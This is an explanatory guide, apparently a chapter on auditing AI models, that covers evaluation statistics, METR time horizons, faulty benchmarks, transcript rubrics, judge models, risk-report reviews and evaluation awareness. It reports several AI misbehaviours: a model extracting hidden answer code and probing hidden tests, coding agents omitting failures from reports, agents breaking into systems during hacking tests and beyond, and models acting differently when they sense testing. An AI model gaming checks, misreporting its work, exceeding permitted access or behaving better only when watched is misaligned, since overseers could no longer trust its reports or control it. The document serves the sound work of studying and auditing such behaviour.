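The basic measure is the success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of runs. It estimates the model's true rate, the share of successes an auditor would see after an unlimited number of runs. In a small sample, chance can push the two far apart, so auditors should also report a 95% confidence interval. This is a range worked out by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a large number of runs n and an observed rate p̂, a good approximation is:

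p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

With 40 successes in 100 runs, the range is about 30% to 50%.

The approximation is inaccurate when the sample is small or the result is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose auditors attack a safeguard 50 times and it never fails. The formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the safeguard is perfect. An exact calculation uses the chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs, which is (1 − f)^50 if the true failure rate is f. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 5.8%, so the auditors can rule out failure rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a 6% failure rate, the safeguard would let through 60,000 of a million dangerous requests. To rule out rates of 1% or more with the same confidence, the auditors would need about 300 runs without a failure.

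In AISI's 2026 tests of attacks on simulated networks, one result was three successes in 10 runs and another was six in 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. The second success rate is twice the first, but the intervals overlap between 26% and 65%.

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the probability that nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly if the true rates were the same. That probability is about 37%, so these counts alone are weak evidence of a real difference. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 runs each, the intervals would be about 21% to 40% and 50% to 70%, and the difference would be clear.

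Small samples are still enough for some questions. If the criterion is whether a model can complete the attack at all, one genuine success shows that it can.

### When an attacker can try again

An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

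A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But if the 30% came from three successes in 10 runs, the true rate could be as low as 7%, which gives about a 50% chance over ten attempts, or as high as 65%, which makes success almost certain.

The formula can badly overstate the danger when an auditor applies it to an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average would be around 50%, which the formula would turn into 99.9% over ten attempts. But if the model really cannot do a third of the tasks, no number of retries will take it much above 67%. The auditor should apply the formula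 to each task separately and then average the results.

Real attacks may also break the assumption of independence. A failed break-in can alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder, or teach the attacker something that makes it easier.

### Statistical guidance for AI tests

Running the same task repeatedly causes a similar problem for the confidence interval. Suppose the 50 attacks on the safeguard were five different attacks, each repeated ten times. If repeats of an attack always have the same outcome, the auditors have only five independent observations. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out then rises from about 6% to 45%.

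*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard statistical methods to this and other problems in AI testing. It recommends treating related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, as a cluster and calculating the uncertainty from the clusters. It also recommends comparing two models question by question when both have taken the same test. Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions. Both get the same 120 right and the same 50 wrong, while 20 are right only for A and 10 only for B. Model A scores 70% and model B 65%. If the auditor treats the scores as unrelated, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. Comparing the answers in pairs reduces the margin to about 5 points, because it removes the variation from some questions being hard for both models.

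*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. An auditor can measure the first very precisely by running a fixed set of questions many times. Criteria are usually about the second, which stays uncertain because a different set of questions might have given a different result.

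### Human baselines and METR's time horizon

A score is easier to interpret next to a human baseline, the performance of people on the same tasks. A model that scores 60% looks weak if experts score 90% and strong if they score 40%. The baseline depends on who the people were, how long they had and whether they could use the same tools as the model.

METR uses human baselines to measure how difficult its tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

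METR first pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person has less effect than in an ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

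The model then attempts about 230 tasks several times each, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to these results, which is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is one hour in this example. If β were 0.6, success would fall more gradually with task length. The 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

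METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment. The software draws a new sample from the existing families of similar tasks, then from the tasks in each family, then from the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Because the bootstrap draws whole families first, it accounts for the clustering that Miller warns about.

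A four-hour horizon means that a model succeeds in half its attempts at tasks that take people four hours. It is not a measure of how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish these tasks much faster than people. Because half the attempts at a four-hour task would fail, a company can't safely hand over every task shorter than four hours. METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limitations that some tasks are worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

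### How firm the horizons are

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A test needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, but Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

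The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) released the enlarged suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Its later analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

Analysts can also reach different horizons from the same runs. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks that it should have found easy. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without those failures the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published gave a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR asked, Anthropic said that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the change mainly showed how much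 a few tasks can affect the result. The small number of tasks had also been a problem in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours. According to *how to game the metr plot*, that range contained only 14 tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The confidence intervals became 14% wider, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR had made every task look 30% too short, for example, each model's horizon would be wrong by about the same proportion and the growth rate would hardly change. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias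 that could affect the doubling time. An auditor deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still needs an accurate horizon for that model, which a reliable trend does not provide.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Even if the horizons were precise, their construct validity would still be in question. Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that real work often requires cooperation, judgement about what is worth doing, and care with limited resources. Witkin also criticises the human sample as small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

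METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Horizons also differ between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. But Witkin's conclusion goes further than this evidence. A model that can complete an eight-hour programming task has an ability that matters for some risks, even if it could not do a programmer's job.

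Newer tests support the narrower criticism. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its own index of benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that point to much shorter horizons on real work than forecasts based on METR's chart. But staff may give better models harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

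METR has started testing some of what its older tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are closer to real research, but people have to score them and may disagree.

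### Faulty test questions

Even a realistic task gives wrong results if its answer key is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 real software problems, each with automated tests of whether a solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

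OpenAI found faulty checks in 59.4% of the problems it examined, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to examine the problems where faults were most likely. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but in ways the faulty checks did not accept, would score at most 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model might pass a faulty check by reproducing the expected answer from memory. A higher score could then reflect better recall instead of better programming.

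OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, in 2026. An auditor should examine a new benchmark's questions before relying on its scores. These should include some questions that models pass, because a check that is too lenient will accept bad solutions. Specialists can solve a random sample themselves, trying several valid approaches to each problem. If they find faults, the auditor can report the score with and without the affected questions.

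A small share of faulty tasks matters most when a criterion demands very high reliability. If 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible, no model can score above 98%. METR notes that every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero. It thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Weak models and weak tests

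A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the auditor failed to draw out its full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an auditor obtained and the best score a determined user could get.

METR tries to reduce this gap before it starts the main test. It runs the new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and passes it the results), and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then measures the model on a separate, larger set. If METR made these adjustments on the larger set, the setup might suit those tasks and overstate the model's ability on others. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.

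An auditor can estimate how much of the gap remains by examining the failures. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, the threshold is 70%, and 15 of the 60 failures came from crashed tools, refusals or exhausted budgets. If the model would otherwise have passed all 15, its score would be 55%. With 100 tasks, chance can move the score by about 10 points in either direction, so the auditor should allow for a true rate as high as about 65%. That is still below the threshold, but closer than the 50% obtained by adding the same margin to the original score.

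The auditor can then test whether more effort keeps raising the score. If the model scores 55% with a million tokens per task, 57% with four million and 58% with 16 million, further increases will probably add little. If it scores 55%, 63% and 71% with the same token budgets, the auditor has not found the model's limit, and its score is already above the threshold.

None of this gives a guaranteed upper limit, because better techniques may appear after the audit. A developer can allow for this by setting a warning level below the real threshold, for example by strengthening its safeguards at 55% when the danger is thought to begin at 70%. The developer has to judge how large that margin should be, and the auditor should ask what evidence it used.

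### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one scoring decision can matter. METR (2026) ran the model on its usual software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it submitted partial work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

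METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit, so it was not a neutral compromise. With little data on where success starts to fall, very different curves could fit the results, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

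The best way to score a cheating attempt depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor is testing whether the model can do long software projects as instructed, the attempt is not a success. But it doesn't prove that the model can't do the work, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting these attempts as failures could therefore make the estimated horizon too short. If the auditor is worried that a model might break out of restrictions to reach a goal, finding and exploiting a hidden flaw is evidence of a dangerous ability. The auditor could measure this ability with a separate test, since adding it to a software score would mix two properties.

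Identifying cheating also takes judgement. METR flags suspicious runs using other language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. Any missed cheating counts as a success and raises the horizon. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If a task does not clearly forbid a shortcut, one reviewer may see cheating where another sees a clever solution. Auditors can limit such disagreements by defining cheating before the runs begin, and can report the result under each reasonable way of treating cheating runs, as METR did with its three figures.

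METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

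METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max produced a more usable measurement. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. The range was wide, but even its upper end was under six hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that it had to base its judgement on other evidence. That evidence makes the conclusion plausible, but the company under assessment supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend drawn from earlier models could miss a sudden jump in the newest one.

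## Turning model behaviour into written findings

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on which attempts counted as cheating, and people could decide that only by checking what the model had done. Most audits need some checking of this kind, because a count of how often a model did something doesn't show why the model did it, how much harm it could have caused or whether it would do the same in ordinary use.

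Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins that happened during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of a mistake in the setup. A model that noticed this and carried on would be far more worrying than one that never noticed, yet either would add one break-in to the total. Critics have disputed Anthropic's description of the incidents. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Calvin adds that the company later walked this back.

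### Reading transcripts and writing a rubric

An auditor works from transcripts, each a record of what a model received, wrote and did in one run. A transcript includes the model's written reasoning if the developer shares it. The auditor has to know that the model could not edit the record. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record a model's actions as critical to security.

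A coding agent may sometimes hide its failures, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists among the faults the company tests for. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. To investigate, an auditor might read 50 transcripts from start to finish, without a list of faults to look for, and note anything odd. The auditor then sorts the notes into groups, such as runs where the agent leaves a failed check out of its final report and runs where it claims to have run a check that it skipped. The auditor keeps reading until new transcripts stop producing new groups.

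A rubric, or scoring guide, turns each group into a rule that someone else can apply. For example, a rule could count a transcript if the final report omits a failure that the agent saw and that would have changed what a sensible user did next. "The agent misled the user" is too vague. The rubric also needs borderline examples, such as a report that mentions the failure only once, on its fortieth line.

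Severity needs a separate scale, because 30 trivial omissions and one that hides the loss of customer data should not produce the same average as 31 moderate ones. Motive should also be assessed separately. If the agent remarks in its reasoning that the user will never check, that is evidence of intent, but the absence of such a remark doesn't show that the omission was innocent.

A badly chosen scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a test on suicide and self-harm that scores only refusals. A model that refused every question would score very well but leave a person in crisis without help. Anthropic also warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth, so raters need to see whole conversations.

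Once the rubric is ready, the auditor applies it to a fresh batch of transcripts, because the categories are bound to fit the transcripts they were drawn from. The written finding gives a frequency and examples. For instance, it might state that the agent hid a failure in 12 of 400 runs, 11 of them minor, and then show a typical case and the worst one. If the report included only the worst case, readers would probably think it was typical.

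### How far two readers agree

At least two people should label the same transcripts independently, because a rule that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else.

| | Rater B: failure hidden | Rater B: not hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: failure hidden | 20 | 10 |
| Rater A: not hidden | 10 | 60 |

The raters agree on 80 of the 100, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each of them labels 30% of the transcripts as hidden failures. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have chosen "hidden" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both "not hidden" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters used:

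kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.52 counts as "moderate", though the cut-offs are only a convention. The figure is also imprecise. With 100 transcripts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa matters most for rare behaviour, where raw agreement can be high mostly by chance. If two raters review 100 transcripts, flag the same two, clear the same 90 and each flag four that the other clears, they agree 92% of the time. But because each flagged only 6%, they would agree about 89% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.29.

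When kappa is poor, reading the disagreements is the most useful step. In the first example, nearly all of the 20 disputed transcripts might be reports that mention the failure vaguely, and one extra sentence in the rubric could settle them. The raters would then need to score new transcripts to test whether the change worked. Even a high kappa shows only that the raters apply the rule consistently. Two programmers may agree that an omission was harmless when a specialist in medical software would know it was not.

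### Correcting a judge model's count

People can label hundreds of transcripts, but a large audit may produce millions. Auditors therefore use a language model, called a judge model, to label transcripts according to the rubric, and they measure its errors against a sample that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it does not flag.

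If the judge flags 5% of transcripts, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the true rate is well below 5%:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

About 230 of every 10,000 transcripts would be real cases, and the judge would catch 207 of them. It would also flag 293 of the 9,770 clean transcripts. More than half of its 500 flags would therefore be false alarms, even though it would classify about 97% of transcripts correctly.

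The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the judge's errors. If the specificity were 96%, the true rate would be 1.2%, and at 98% it would be 3.4%. An auditor who checked the judge on 200 clean transcripts and saw six false alarms would estimate the specificity at 97%, but the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 6%. The true rate could then be anything from zero to about 4.4%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. To measure the sensitivity, people have to read some of the transcripts the judge did not flag and look for real cases it missed.

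Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how hard that is. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff found this set, which contained a fourth incident, only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The new search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

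This is reassuring, but the known cases are a weak test of the method. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also designed the wider search after it knew what the four looked like, and Claude never saw a transcript that the initial scan had passed over.

### Tools for finding and grading behaviour

Auditors can now use ready-made tools for much of this work. Anthropic's Petri, for example, helps them explore problems that nobody has yet defined closely. The auditor describes a scenario in a few sentences. One model then plays the user and simulates the software around the model under test, and another scores the conversation for a range of behaviours. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing even when the scenario made clear that the conduct was harmless, such as a company dumping clean water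 in the sea. Anthropic suspected that the models were reacting to the pattern of a familiar story, which it could not have inferred from the number of reports alone. However, Petri's simulated environments can look artificial to the model under test.

Bloom, also from Anthropic, starts with a behaviour the auditor has defined, writes many scenarios to bring it out, runs them and scores the results. Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with human labels and tested whether Bloom could tell ordinary models from models that researchers had given a particular quirk. The second test is weaker evidence that Bloom would catch a fault nobody planted than that it can detect planted quirks.

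Transluce's Docent searches existing transcripts. An auditor describes a behaviour in plain words, and Docent finds likely examples and groups similar ones. UK AISI's Inspect runs tests and keeps detailed logs, and a companion tool, Inspect Scout, scans transcripts and lets the auditor compare its labels with human ones. Such tools may be good at spotting a skipped check and poor at spotting flattery, so no single accuracy figure can cover them, and the auditor needs a labelled sample for each new question. A search also finds only what someone thought to describe, so people still have to read some transcripts without a question in mind.

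### Reviewing a developer's written argument

Some of the most important evidence in an audit is already in prose. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of a particular kind, and METR published reviews of several of the reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

A reviewer starts by splitting the argument into claims that could each be wrong. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of autonomous actions by Anthropic's models leading to catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The argument relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic also worked through nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning the training data of future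 models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave each claim separate grades for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement. Separate grades let a reviewer accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR classed an issue as critical if it would probably change the report's main conclusion, significant if it would add real doubt to a claim, and minor if it would do neither. The published review lists three significant issues, nine minor ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, many of which Anthropic then addressed by revising its report.

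METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, and mostly agreed with the other two claims. It mainly objected that misbehaviour might not require hidden planning. Training could make it "instinctual", in which case the model's written reasoning would look innocent, so monitors would find nothing.

Non-public evidence strengthened this objection. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception and similar misbehaviour. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who accepted it would have relied on a mistake.

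METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it had completed only one such interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but judged the evidence for it inadequate. The evidence was mainly a survey that asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The review points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely"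 and the result would have seemed reassuring.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the statement inaccurate in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which is sensible because the updated version omits a problem that METR had found.

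METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had not shown that Opus 4.6 could automate a dangerous field of research, and there were no credible reports of the model doing so after months of public use. METR also identified a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could carry out all the experiments and greatly speed up progress while people still chose the direction.

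METR had more access for some reviews than for others. For a March 2026 review, it read five passages that the public report left out and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. The November review of the same report's section on automated research drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data, so its conclusions should count for more.

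### Wording the confidence

None of these conclusions includes a probability. In its 2025 review, METR calls the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and, for use inside Anthropic, "very low" in the main text. The difference matters because these are steps on a scale. Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, as ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader cannot tell which step METR meant. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by defining each term once, for instance "very low" as a chance below 1%.

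In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger.

A true statement can still give the wrong impression of certainty. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, with the estimate more likely too high than too low, though it was also plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's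 leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor should challenge such wording, because readers of the public version would have assumed the figure was comfortably below two.

### Evaluation awareness

A larger sample does not correct for evaluation awareness. If a model recognises every test and behaves well because of it, 10,000 good results are no better than 100 as evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

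To measure whether awareness of being tested affects a model's choices, Anthropic has an investigator review each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

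cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The missing estimate matters a great deal. Imagine that auditors saw serious misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, all of it among the 57% in which awareness played no such part. If the other 43% would otherwise have gone the same way, the rate without awareness would be about 1.8%. But if awareness had prevented misbehaviour in every one of the 43%, the rate would be 44%. The second case is far-fetched, though the published percentages do not rule it out.

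Experiments have found that models can behave better or worse when they think they are being tested. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning, and more when they did not. OpenAI later compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in similar cases from actual use. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in actual use. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that believes it is in a hacking exercise may take a warning as part of the puzzle.

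Evaluation awareness is also getting harder to detect. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. METR argued in its 2025 review that a model might learn to recognise tests without reasoning about it in writing, so an auditor who counts remarks like "this is probably a test" in transcripts will get only a minimum figure for how often the model recognises tests.

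Auditors can make tests more realistic by using genuine files, working tools and tasks taken from real use. METR suggests checking the realism by asking a model to tell tests from real use, preferably after training it to do this well. If even the trained model does no better than guessing, the tests are probably realistic enough for models of that ability. This result can quickly go out of date. OpenAI finds that the next generation of models may easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous one.

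Examining a model's internals could reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it never writes this down. Researchers can also suppress the internal signal, run the same scenario again and see whether behaviour gets worse, which would supply the estimate that cheema asks for. But they have to show that the signal represents "this is a test" and not, say, general suspicion, and that any change in behaviour didn't come from damaging the model. Comparing the result with a run that makes a random change of the same size helps to check for damage. Few outside auditors have the access to do any of this.

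Evidence from actual use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but the situations auditors worry about most may rarely arise. OpenAI combines this evidence with fixed tests and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. In 2025, METR told Anthropic that Anthropic's statements about finding no concerning incidents would be more convincing if the company put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

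For now, comparing tests with actual use seems the most informative of the three, because it can show how inaccurate the tests are. In OpenAI's study, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in actual use. Such tests may therefore be good enough to rank models but a poor guide to how often a given model will misbehave. Auditors need to know that frequency when a criterion sets a maximum rate.

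### Investigating misbehaviour after it happens

After a real incident, investigators know that the model misbehaved outside a test, but they may not know why. METR published a framework for such cases on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings.

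Part of the framework deals with root causes. According to The Decoder, METR asks whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The last question matters because a developer can easily block the exact action that caused the trouble without changing the underlying tendency.

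Besides transcripts and interviews, investigators would need the ability to run every model involved, so they could recreate the situation and change one feature at a time. If the agents stopped attacking once the instructions named the permitted targets, unclear instructions would be a likely cause. If they attacked anyway, the investigators would look more closely at what training had rewarded. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

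### Reaching one conclusion

METR combined numbers and descriptions on a large scale in its November 2026 study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark scores on a single scale. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain that last figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

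The descriptive evidence came from about 15 interviews, staff surveys and internal documents, and METR considered it consistent with a doubling. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for chance but not for the choice of method. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident in its current assessment. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also mention disagreements within METR's team.

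Readers cannot repeat this weighing of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. This is a serious reason, but the public still has to take more on trust than METR did.

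In METR's study the two kinds of evidence mostly agreed. When they seem to conflict, the auditor should first check whether they do. For example, the coding agent might hide no failures in 300 test runs, while someone reading customers' transcripts finds six clear cases. If the six came from 5,000 transcripts, the rate is about 0.1%, and a test with 300 runs would usually miss something that rare. If they came from 100 transcripts, the rate is 6%, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

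The auditor can then rebuild the six cases as tests. If the agent hides the failures again, the original tests probably left out a condition that matters, such as long tasks or impatient users. If it reports them honestly, it may have recognised the test, or the rebuilt version may lack something present in the original cases.

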